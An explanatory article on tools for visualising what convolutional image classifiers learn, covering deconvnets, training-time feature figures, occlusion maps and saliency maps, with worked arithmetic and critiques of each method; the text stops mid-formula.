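# Visualising how convolutional image classifiers learn: Picasso and related tools

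## What training changes inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "espresso" or "school bus". Through most of the 2010s, the usual design was the convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters over an image in successive layers and produces a score for each class. Training starts with random values for the filters and adjusts them using labelled pictures until the correct class usually gets the highest score. The result is thousands or millions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about which properties of a picture led to its label.

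Visualisation tools turn those numbers into pictures. One is Picasso, a free web application that Henderson and Rothe (2017) offered as a guard against cases where the usual performance figures obscure what a network has learned. Other tools record the network during training as well as after it. All of these tools draw on the same few quantities, which a small network can illustrate.

### One image through a small network

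*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes a teaching tool built around a network called Tiny VGG. The network sorts pictures into ten everyday classes, including espresso, orange, ladybug and lifeboat. Its input is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, represented as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

The first operation is convolution. A filter, which many papers call a kernel, is a small grid of weights, 3 by 3 in Tiny VGG. At each position on the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products, and then adds the filter's bias, a constant. For example, a patch of a single-colour image that is dark on the left and bright on the right might have rows (1, 2, 8), (0, 3, 9) and (1, 2, 7). If all three rows of the filter are (−1, 0, 1), the rows of the patch give −1 + 0 + 8 = 7, 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 and −1 + 0 + 7 =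 6, which add up to 22. With a bias of −2, the result is 20. Swapping the patch's left and right columns would change the result to −24, and a patch of even brightness would give −2.

The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The three results become 20, 0 and 0, so this filter now responds to vertical edges that are darker on the left and outputs zero for the other two patches. Without a step like this, two successive convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

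The filter uses the same nine weights at every position. A window three pixels wide fits into a row of 64 pixels in 64 − 3 + 1 = 62 places, so the output is a 62 by 62 grid, called a feature map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) derives this formula for a filter that moves one pixel at a time without padding at the borders. For a colour image, the filter has a separate 3 by 3 slice for each colour, 27 weights in all, and the network adds the three results. Each convolutional layer of Tiny VGG has ten filters and produces ten feature maps. A filter in the second layer takes all ten maps as input, which is how later layers come to respond to combinations of edges and eventually to things like car headlights.

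A unit is one filter together with the feature map it produces; some papers call it a neuron or a channel. An activation is the value a unit outputs for a given image at a given position, such as the 20 above. A representation is all the activations of one layer for one image, joined into a single vector.

Tiny VGG shrinks its maps by max pooling after every second convolution. *CNN 101* (2020), which describes an interactive viewer for the same network, gives the pooling window as 2 by 2. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so a block holding 20, 0, 4 and 11 becomes 20. This halves the map's width and height and discards the largest value's position within the block. The map width goes from 64 to 62, 60, 30, 28, 26 and then 13, and the last pooling layer holds 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 activations.

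The output layer connects each of the ten classes to all 1,690 activations. For each class, it multiplies every activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a bias to get a raw score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, with only three classes and logits of 2 for espresso, 1 for orange and 0 for ladybug, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The word "logit" comes from the two-class case, where the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains.

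### One weight update

If the picture in that three-class example shows an orange, the network's prediction is wrong. Training usually measures a classifier's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Here the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. It would be zero if that probability were 100%.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and the rule is:

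new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that an engineer chooses before training. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. That gives 0.665 for espresso, −0.755 for orange and 0.090 for ladybug. The gradient of a weight in the output layer is the gradient at its logit multiplied by the activation that the weight acts on.

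If an activation has the value 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight from this activation to orange has a gradient of −0.755 × 2 = −1.51, so it goes up by 0.151. The activation's weight to espresso goes down by 0.133 and its weight to ladybug by 0.018. If the same image passes through again with only these three weights changed, the logits are 1.73 for espresso, 1.30 for orange and −0.04 for ladybug. The probability of orange rises from 24.5% to 35.7%, and the loss falls to 1.03.

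Tiny VGG has 19,920 adjustable numbers, of which 16,910 are in the output layer. The other 3,010 belong to the filters, and backpropagation computes their gradients by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. No gradient passes through a position where ReLU has output zero. Each first-layer filter is applied at 62 × 62 = 3,844 positions, and its gradient sums the contributions from all of them, so the filter changes according to what would have reduced the loss across the whole image. Training directly changes only the weights and biases. The number of layers, the size of the filters and the pooling rule stay fixed, and the activations change only because the weights do.

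In practice, the procedure averages the gradient over a batch, a small group of images, before it updates the weights. An iteration is one weight update on one batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, after which the procedure reshuffles the images into new batches. Tiny VGG's ten classes have about 5,000 training images in total, so with batches of 50 (a number picked for easy arithmetic) an epoch would take about 100 iterations. In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers of weights, on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. This took around 120 epochs and nearly 1.2 million iterations.

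The training set is the collection of images used to compute these updates. Engineers hold back a second collection, the validation set, and run it through the network at intervals to see how well the current weights classify images that are never used to update them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one iteration of training. The final checkpoint is enough to use a classifier, but studying how its filters formed takes many. Researchers have to decide to save these before they know which iterations will be interesting.

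### What loss and accuracy curves measure

Engineers usually track a training run with two curves, the average loss and the accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct). They use both because gradient descent needs a smooth quantity to work on, while people judge a classifier by how often it is right (Dive into Deep Learning, *Softmax Regression Implementation*). The loss can fall without any change in accuracy. The update cut the orange's loss by more than a quarter, but espresso still had the highest score.

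A ten-class network with random weights should be right about 10% of the time; Dive into Deep Learning measured 9.25% for an untrained one. After training, Tiny VGG classified 70.8% of its validation images correctly. The practitioners whom Liu and colleagues interviewed take a violently fluctuating training loss as a sign of trouble. They see a wide gap between training and validation error as a sign of overfitting, which means that the network does well on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. No gap may mean that the network has too little capacity for the task. The practitioners also complained that they couldn't tell from a single error figure for all classes why or when a run had stalled.

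The curves also cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on the images used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are smaller, always appear at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort them by shape, by number of white pixels or by location, and a test set made the same way cannot show which rule it uses. The network they trained had learned location, and it did no better than guessing once they moved the shapes around.

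Location is a proxy feature here, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. In a possibly apocryphal story, the weather was a proxy feature for an army tank detector, which had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with no sliding filters, and Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional design would rule out the location shortcut. That seems too strong for a network like Tiny VGG, whose output layer has a separate weight for every position. Either way, such a network could still classify the images by counting white pixels.

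Full-sized networks show the same ambiguity. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 points, but two copies still gave different labels about 16% of the time. On heavily pixelated versions, the average dropped to 19.7% and the spread grew to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean pictures barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this problem to medical imaging. If two seeds of one model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models is weaker evidence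 than it seems that one is better.

Different behaviour does not by itself reveal which properties each network relies on. To get at that, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, damaged one property at a time. They cut pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves colour and texture in place but breaks up outlines and parts. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe and another convolutional network, EfficientNetV2, scored 93.1% and 93.2% on the intact pictures. After the shuffling they kept 62% and 42% of that accuracy. A second ResNet-50, with the same layers but an older and simpler training recipe, scored slightly higher on intact pictures, 95.4%, and kept only 28%. So training alone, with the architecture held fixed, can greatly change what a network depends on. (The test used 800 pictures, most of them chosen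 because a ResNet-50 already classified them confidently, so the intact scores are flattering.)

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but this is disputed. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the network relies on a property and how much useful information the damage destroyed. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which bends shapes. They chose strengths that reduced the separation between categories by similar amounts on a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. All five convolutional networks they tested did worse with the blur than with the warping. Because they also replaced the shuffling with warping, the two results do not directly contradict each other, and which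 cue dominates is unsettled. Despite the objection, the 62% and 42% remain valid as a comparison between networks, because both received the same shuffled pictures.

### Examining one saved network, or following the run

Tests of this kind require someone to suspect a particular factor, such as shape or weather, before designing the damage. Visualisation tools can help identify such factors, and Liu and colleagues divide them into two families. Feature-oriented methods examine what a specific network responds to, usually after training has finished. Evolution-oriented methods show how a network's weights or answers change over the training iterations. Liu and colleagues found that most existing work was feature-oriented.

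Feature-oriented methods can also show how a network changes during training, and several groups have used them this way by comparing pictures from different checkpoints. Liu and colleagues argue that with so many filters, images and iterations, it is hard to know which ones to compare, and that changes between the chosen checkpoints go unseen.

What ends up on the screen is nearly always one of four things.

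| What the tool draws | How it gets there | What a viewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the input image | Alters parts of the image, or takes derivatives with respect to its pixels, and records the effect on a class score | Which parts of this picture the answer depends on |
| Single units | Finds or synthesises images that produce high activations in one unit | What kind of pattern the unit responds to |
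| Whole representations | Projects each image's activation vector down to a point on a plane | Which images the network treats as similar |
| Weights or errors over time | Logs them at intervals during the run | When something changed, and in which layer or class |

The first three need only one checkpoint, though a tool can repeat them for many. The fourth is available only if somebody logged the training run. None of the four can replace the others. A heatmap over a photograph of a tank doesn't show which unit responded to the treads, and an error curve shows neither that unit nor which parts of the photograph affected the classification.

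Tools also differ in how they are built, and Picasso's subtitle describes it as "modular". In a modular tool, the code that computes a visualisation is separate from both the model and the interface, so each can be replaced without rewriting the others. Henderson and Rothe never define the word, but their design fits this reading. Users can add a visualisation to Picasso by writing its code and a web-page template, without changing the rest of the application. To change the network, they point a configuration file at different checkpoint files and supply short functions that prepare the image and translate the output into class names. Modularity makes a tool easier to extend but does not change which family it belongs to, and the two visualisations that came with Picasso are both feature-oriented.

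## Zeiler and Fergus: features drawn at eight points in training

Only the first layer of a convolutional network is easy to draw. Its filters have one slice per colour, so a 7 by 7 filter can be shown as a 7 by 7 colour picture. A third-layer filter may have 256 slices, one for each feature map beneath it, and can't be shown this way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) drew units in the higher layers by taking a photograph that strongly activates the unit and tracing the activation back to the pixels. They did this for a finished network and at eight points during its training.

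An older method synthesised an image that maximises a unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus objected that one ideal image does not show the range of inputs the unit responds to, and they preferred to work from real photographs.

### From one activation back to pixels

Their tool is a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers of a trained classifier in reverse. Zeiler and others had proposed deconvnets in 2011 as a way to learn from unlabelled images. Here the deconvnet uses the classifier's own filters and is not trained.

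The procedure begins by running a photograph through the network. The researcher picks one activation, usually the highest in a unit's feature map, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. Unpooling, rectification and filtering then carry the remaining value down one layer, and these steps repeat until the result is an image.

Unpooling has to reverse max pooling, which keeps no record of where in its window each maximum was. During the forward pass the tool therefore stores these positions, in variables that Zeiler and Fergus call switches. For a 2 by 2 block with 20 and 0 above 4 and 11, the switch records "top left". If the value that comes down from the layer above is 6, unpooling puts the 6 at the top left and zeros in the other three places. The 4 and the 11 are lost. Had the 20 been at the bottom right, the 6 would have landed there, even though the pooled value would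 have been the same. (The network in the paper pools over overlapping 3 by 3 windows, which changes nothing in principle.)

Rectification applies ReLU again on the way back to the image. The classifier's activations are never negative after ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either.

Filtering on the way down uses the transposed filter, which spreads one number over nine positions in proportion to the weights, whereas the 3 by 3 filter on the way up turns nine values into one number. With the earlier edge filter, whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1), the 6 becomes three rows of (−6, 0, 6), a small edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Copies from neighbouring positions add up where they overlap.

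This is close to computing the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) pointed out. The main difference is at the ReLU steps. Backpropagation blocks a value wherever the input to ReLU was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks a value if it is itself negative, regardless of the forward input. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compares the two rules side by side. In a footnote to the published version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus report that they also tried backpropagation's rule and got much less clear pictures.

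### What the pictures showed during training

The network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Training it for 70 epochs took about 12 days on one graphics card.

For the finished network, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine highest activations of each selected unit separately and printed the projections beside the matching pieces of the photographs. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 units responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 units to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied positions. The nine photographs for one layer 5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

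The training-time figure shows features from a random subset of units in each convolutional layer at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. For each unit at each epoch, Zeiler and Fergus took the training image that activated it most strongly and projected that activation down to pixels. The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They took this as a reason to train networks until they have fully converged.

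The pictures show only roughly when features develop. With batches of 128 images, one epoch is about 10,000 weight updates, so the earliest picture comes late in the development of a simple edge filter. There is also no picture between epochs 40 and 64, so readers can't tell whether a change happened at epoch 45 or epoch 60. Zeiler and Fergus lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving, but didn't report the epochs at which they did so. Smaller steps make weights settle, so some of the late change in the upper layers could come from this schedule. They judged convergence by eye, for one network. Later groups measured the order in which layers settle.

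Some units' pictures change abruptly from one epoch to the next. Zeiler and Fergus explain that this happens when a different photograph starts to produce the strongest activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 8.1 for a picture of a spaniel and 8.0 for a picture of a clock, and some epochs later it is 8.2 for the spaniel and 8.3 for the clock. The activations have hardly changed, but the figure now shows the clock instead of the spaniel. Conversely, a unit's responses to thousands of other photographs may change while the spaniel still produces the strongest activation, and the figure will look stable. Running the same images through every checkpoint would remove the jumps, though some of those images might hardly activate the unit by the end of training.

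### How the pictures changed the network

Zeiler and Fergus also used visualisation to look for faults. Pictures of the first-layer filters during training showed that a few dominated the rest. To fix this, they rescaled any filter in the convolutional layers whose root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared weights) exceeded 0.1, bringing it back to 0.1. A filter at 0.25, for example, would have all its weights multiplied by 0.4, which keeps its pattern and reduces its strength. They call this step crucial, especially in the first layer, where the pixel values run from roughly −128 to 128.

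They then examined AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition and the model for their own network. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The pictures of its second layer contained aliasing, which means false patterns caused by sampling too sparsely. AlexNet applies its 11 by 11 first-layer filters at every fourth pixel, a stride of 4. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, each step lands on a different part of the pattern, and the filter returns to the same part only after five steps, or 20 pixels. The second layer then receives stripes four times too wide. A stride of 2 samples the image densely enough to register the true spacing.

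Zeiler and Fergus therefore changed the first layer to 7 by 7 filters with a stride of 2. The new filters were more distinct, fewer were "dead", and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. The error on the ImageNet validation images also fell. In the table, top-1 error is 100% minus the accuracy, and top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

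| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more units in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The redesign cut top-1 error by 2.1 points and top-5 error by 1.6. (The paper's text gives 1.7 for top-5, which matches a comparison with AlexNet's published 18.2%.) Some of this improvement may have come from changes outside the first layer. The redesigned network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer, and it had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had sparse ones because it was split across two graphics cards. Adding units to those three layers then cut top-1 error by another 0.9 points, but Zeiler and Fergus don't say that any visualisation prompted that change. The visualisations revealed a real fault in AlexNet, but it remains unclear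 how much the fault had reduced its accuracy.

### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a projection resembles a small piece of the original photograph because the switches are specific to that photograph. Results in their earlier paper, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), hint at how much the switches matter. Deconvnet pictures of a network with max pooling kept many of the edges in the input image. With average pooling, which has no maximum to locate, they had no discernible structure.

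Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found the same dependence when they built a network without pooling layers. Without switches, the deconvnet still produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. They argued that a higher unit responds to so many different inputs that no single image can represent it, so a usable picture has to take its structure from a photograph.

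In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* by keeping the photograph and its switches fixed and changing the unit. In the deeper layers of AlexNet, the resulting picture barely changed when they started from another randomly chosen unit, or even from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. They concluded that such pictures are poor direct descriptions of single units.

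Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) went further in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by using an untrained network. They set all the weights in VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, at random and gave it a photograph of a tabby cat. The deconvnet reproduced the cat in fine detail. With trained weights, it reproduced less of the photograph because the network filtered out some parts.

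A two-pixel example shows how random filters can rebuild an image. The patch has the values (1, 0), and the four filters are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their responses to the patch are 2, 2, −2 and −2. All four filters sum to (0, 0), but the two with positive responses sum to (4, 0), which is the patch at four times the brightness. With hundreds of random filters, the same thing happens approximately for real patches, because the filters that respond positively all point partly in the patch's direction and their other components mostly cancel.

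For this to work, only the filters that responded may contribute, and their weights must be positive. Rectification on the way down keeps the weights positive. The switches mostly limit the contributions to filters that responded, because ReLU has already set negative responses to zero, so the maximum in a pooling window is nearly always positive. Nie and colleagues checked this on a small random network. Its deconvnet picture was noise at first but showed the cat after they added a max-pooling layer.

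Nie and colleagues also tested whether the pictures depend on the network's answer. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed pictures for two randomly chosen class scores and measured the distance between the two pictures. It was much smaller for the deconvnet than for the plain gradient, in both trained and random networks. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed a great deal, but the deconvnet picture hardly changed. They conclude that the deconvnet partly recovers the image, a process unrelated in principle to the network's decisions.

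That conclusion undermines the training-time figure less than it may seem to, because each picture is made in two steps. The procedure first selects the photograph that activates the unit most, then projects that activation. Nie and colleagues fixed the photograph in advance and started from class scores, so their experiments concern only the projection. The selection depends on what the unit has learned, and Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the chosen photograph already represents the unit before the deconvnet is applied. If an upper unit's strongest image keeps changing until epoch 40 and then stays the same, that is evidence about learning, although plain crops of the photographs would have provided it too.

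The sharp detail in the upper-layer pictures is much weaker evidence, because an untrained network given a photograph of a dog can also produce a picture with crisp eyes and a nose. The occlusion experiment in the same paper partly supports the pictures. Covering the region shown in a projection reduced the unit's activity, which confirms where in the photograph the unit was responding, but not that its response depends on the details drawn there.

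The problem also grows with depth. A projection from the first layer passes through no switches, so projecting a single activation returns the filter multiplied by a constant, whatever the photograph. The second layer has one set of switches beneath it, and higher layers can have more. The evidence that the lowest layers settle early is therefore stronger than the evidence that the upper layers develop late. The discovery of the dominant filters doesn't depend on the deconvnet.

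Training can also remove background from an upper unit's picture, but the change may come from the layers below the unit rather than from the unit itself. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights one stage at a time and left the later layers random. They used guided backpropagation, a method from Springenberg and colleagues that resembles the deconvnet but blocks values by the forward rule as well as the backward one. More of the photograph vanished as more convolutional layers received trained weights.

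### Synthetic pictures, and a possible sign of overfitting

The older method that Zeiler and Fergus had set aside, now usually called activation maximisation, does not use a photograph. It typically starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the chosen activation, and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to raise it. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that their own criticism does not apply to this method, because no selected photograph supplies the switches and the switches change as the image does. However, the optimisation needs extra constraints to produce anything a person can recognise.

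Punjabi and Katsaggelos applied the method at several epochs of two training runs in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, presented at the EUSIPCO signal-processing conference in 2017. They trained VGG-16 to separate four ImageNet classes: tree frog, flamingo, pool table and hamburger. They had 5,200 images and kept 400 of them for validation. One run started from random weights. The other used transfer learning, starting from weights already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, except in the last layer, which had to be new. For each class, they synthesised an image that raised the class's score, clipping extreme pixel values and smoothing the image every four steps.

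The run from random weights reached 60% validation accuracy after one epoch and 93% after 23. By epoch 4 its images contained green lines for the frog, pink shapes for the flamingo and a strong horizontal line for the pool table, perhaps the border between felt and wood. The images grew more intricate after that but never looked much like the objects. The pretrained run reached 59% after one epoch, 89% after two and 96% by epoch 8. Its images were more recognisable and showed something like frog eyes by epoch 8 and what may be red balls on felt at epoch 14.

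Neither run produced images that matched those from the original 1,000-class network, which had clear frog eyes, flamingo necks and hamburger buns. Punjabi and Katsaggelos infer that a network develops features only as complex as its task requires, even after pretraining on a harder one. That is plausible, since the colour pink alone does much to distinguish a flamingo from a frog, a pool table or a hamburger. But they visualised only the four class scores, so the detailed units may have survived in earlier layers and stopped affecting those scores.

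Punjabi and Katsaggelos observed overfitting at epoch 20 of the pretrained run, when validation accuracy had slipped from 96% to 93% while the training loss was still falling. The images had also begun to mix features from different classes. Frog eyes appeared in the images for other classes, and pink neck shapes appeared in those for the tree frog and the pool table. They suggest that this confusion of features may be how overfitting reduces a network's ability to tell classes apart, but say this needs more testing.

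A three-point drop in accuracy on 400 validation images is about 12 images, and it comes from a single run. For the run from random weights, they printed only epochs at which validation accuracy had risen, so there is no second case of falling accuracy to compare. They also did not show that the mixed features caused the extra errors, for instance by checking whether the network had started to label pool tables as flamingos.

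## How occlusion maps and saliency maps are computed

A deconvnet picture visualises one unit but doesn't show whether that unit affected the network's answer. Attribution maps are heatmaps over the input image that show how much each region or pixel matters to an output, usually the score of one class. Occlusion maps are computed by covering parts of the image, and saliency maps by taking derivatives.

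### Covering the image one square at a time

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and watched the output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact image through the network and note the probability of the chosen class.
2. Place a grey square in the top left corner, run the altered image and record the new probability.
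3. Restore the image, move the square one step along and repeat, row by row, until it has covered everything.
4. Draw the recorded probabilities as a grid of colours and stretch the grid over the photograph.

The number of positions in a row is (image width − square width) / step + 1. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 32-pixel square and a 16-pixel step, that is 192 / 16 + 1 = 13. The whole map takes 13 × 13 = 169 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. Halving the step raises the number of positions to 625, and a one-pixel step raises it to 37,249.

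*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) notes that covering an image with non-overlapping squares, one at a time, takes 1 + (L/w)² passes, where L is the width of the image and w is the width of each square. That is 50 passes here, but 65,537 for an image 8,192 pixels wide with squares of the same size. The paper's method starts with 16 large squares and subdivides only those that noticeably change the score. It took a median of 176 passes on microscope slides of a billion pixels or more.

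Published maps differ in what they plot. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability, as Henderson and Rothe later did in Picasso, so important regions have low values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, plot the drop in the output, so important regions have high values. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses the relative drop and adds it up over all the masks that cover a pixel. If one mask lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the three values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.75. With a 32-pixel square and a 16-pixel step, most pixels lie under four squares, so the summed map combines four measurements at each of those pixels.

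### The three test images of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus published results for three photographs. At each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation of the layer 5 unit that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the network's label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the label became "tennis ball". Softmax probabilities add up to 100%, so the combined probability of the other classes had to rise, and the ball was still in view.

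In a picture of a car, the strongest layer 5 unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third picture, which contains several objects, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class, Afghan hound, fell when the square covered the dog. A class score combines many units, so the most active unit isn't necessarily the one that affects the score most. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out that the network confused the Afghan hound with an ice lolly, and treats this as a reason to investigate further.

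Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was clearly locating the objects. That is a fair reading of these three pictures, but three chosen examples can't show how often the network does this.

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network represents the same body part similarly in different dogs. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the left eye and computed how the representation changed. They then compared the signs of these changes between pairs of dogs, and repeated the test for the right eye, the nose and random parts of the dog. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In layer 5, the eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069 and the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random parts. In layer 7 the gap was much smaller, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the facial features and 0.073 for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this may be because the upper layers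 distinguish between breeds. Five dogs is a small sample, and even in layer 5 the ranges for the nose (0.079 ± 0.017) and random parts (0.107 ± 0.017) overlap.

### Choosing the size, step and colour

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) notes that people often choose these settings by rule of thumb, and that changing them can alter the map radically. The step causes the least trouble, because a smaller step mainly gives a more detailed map that takes longer to compute. That paper used a 29-pixel square with a step of 3, which gives a 66-by-66 grid and requires 4,356 passes. It interpolated between the grid points because a one-pixel step was too slow.

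The size of the square has a larger effect. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a blank background and tried squares from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because enough of the ball always remained visible for the network to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until it was much larger than the ball. A 53-pixel square overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 19 + 53 − 1 = 71 positions along a row, so the highlighted area can be up to 71 pixels wide. The right size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance, and on which part of the object the network relies on.

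Changing the width of the occluding square by one pixel can affect the results. Bansal and colleagues compared maps made with squares 52, 53 and 54 pixels wide on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The maps looked nearly identical, but when the researchers used them to locate the main object, the error for two standard networks varied by about a tenth of its average. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that removing even a single pixel from a photograph of an elephant changed AlexNet's output, although the signs of such small effects were hard to interpret.

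The colour of the square is the hardest choice, because no colour stands for missing pixels. A grey square removes very little on grey asphalt, but on a bright lawn it hides the grass and adds four sharp edges that the network may never have seen in training. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) notes that blurring, noise, cropping and constant colours all introduce new evidence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that confidence may then fall because the altered picture is strange, not because the covered pixels are gone.

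Two recent experiments indicate how much the fill matters. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept only the most important pixels of ten photographs and filled in the rest. The similarity between the network's representations of the filled picture and the original averaged 0.740 with grey and 0.918 with a heavy blur of the same photograph. However, the method had selected the pixels using the blurred fill, which favours the blur, and the network was a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. When Danese and colleagues replaced constant grey with the average colour of each block in photographs of industrial defects, the share of their map's positive score that fell inside the box around the defect rose by 9.3 percentage points. A generative network can also paint plausible content into the square, as in the 2019 paper on generative models, but then the map also depends on what that network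 paints.

### Why an important patch can look unimportant

Suppose a photograph contains two seals, and a network's score for "seal" is

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

where a and b measure the evidence from each animal. With both in full view, a = b = 1 and the score is 1. Covering either seal leaves the score at 1, so an occlusion map shows no effect at either place. Covering both takes the score to 0. The map is blank over the only two things in the picture that matter.

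Sarpong and Commey attribute the error to the combinations that occlusion leaves out. It measures what a patch adds when everything else is present, but not what it adds when other parts of the image are also covered. Occlusion can also overstate the effect of patches. If the score were the smaller of a and b, covering either seal would reduce it to zero, and the two drops would add up to twice the score.

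*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* gives an example using an image of seals. The smallest region that is enough for a confident answer shows only part of one seal's face, with whiskers, yet the classifier is over 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal prevents a confident answer is much larger, because it has to cover all the evidence. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) found that evidence is also redundant within single objects. Removing part of an animal or object left several classifiers as confident as before, whether the researchers clipped the patch out or replaced it with noise.

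Softmax makes the redundancy problem worse. With two classes whose logits differ by 10, the winner's probability is 99.995%. If covering a patch halves the difference to 5, the probability is still 99.3%, so a map of probabilities hardly changes colour. Plotting logits avoids this, but in the 2019 study, removing the softmax layer did not always solve the redundancy problem. Masks that hide several regions at once can help. Danese and colleagues use random masks that each hide about half of 256 patches, and estimate each patch's effect by regression.

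### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the saliency map for convolutional networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a classifier so simple that the answer is obvious. If the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels,

S(I) = w · I + b

then the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A convolutional network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image I₀ it behaves almost like one. The first-order Taylor approximation is

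S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the derivative of S with respect to I at I₀

Backpropagation computes w, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It starts from the class score instead of the loss and continues back to the pixels, while the weights stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all pixels at once.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest:

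M(i, j) = max over the colours c of |w(i, j, c)|

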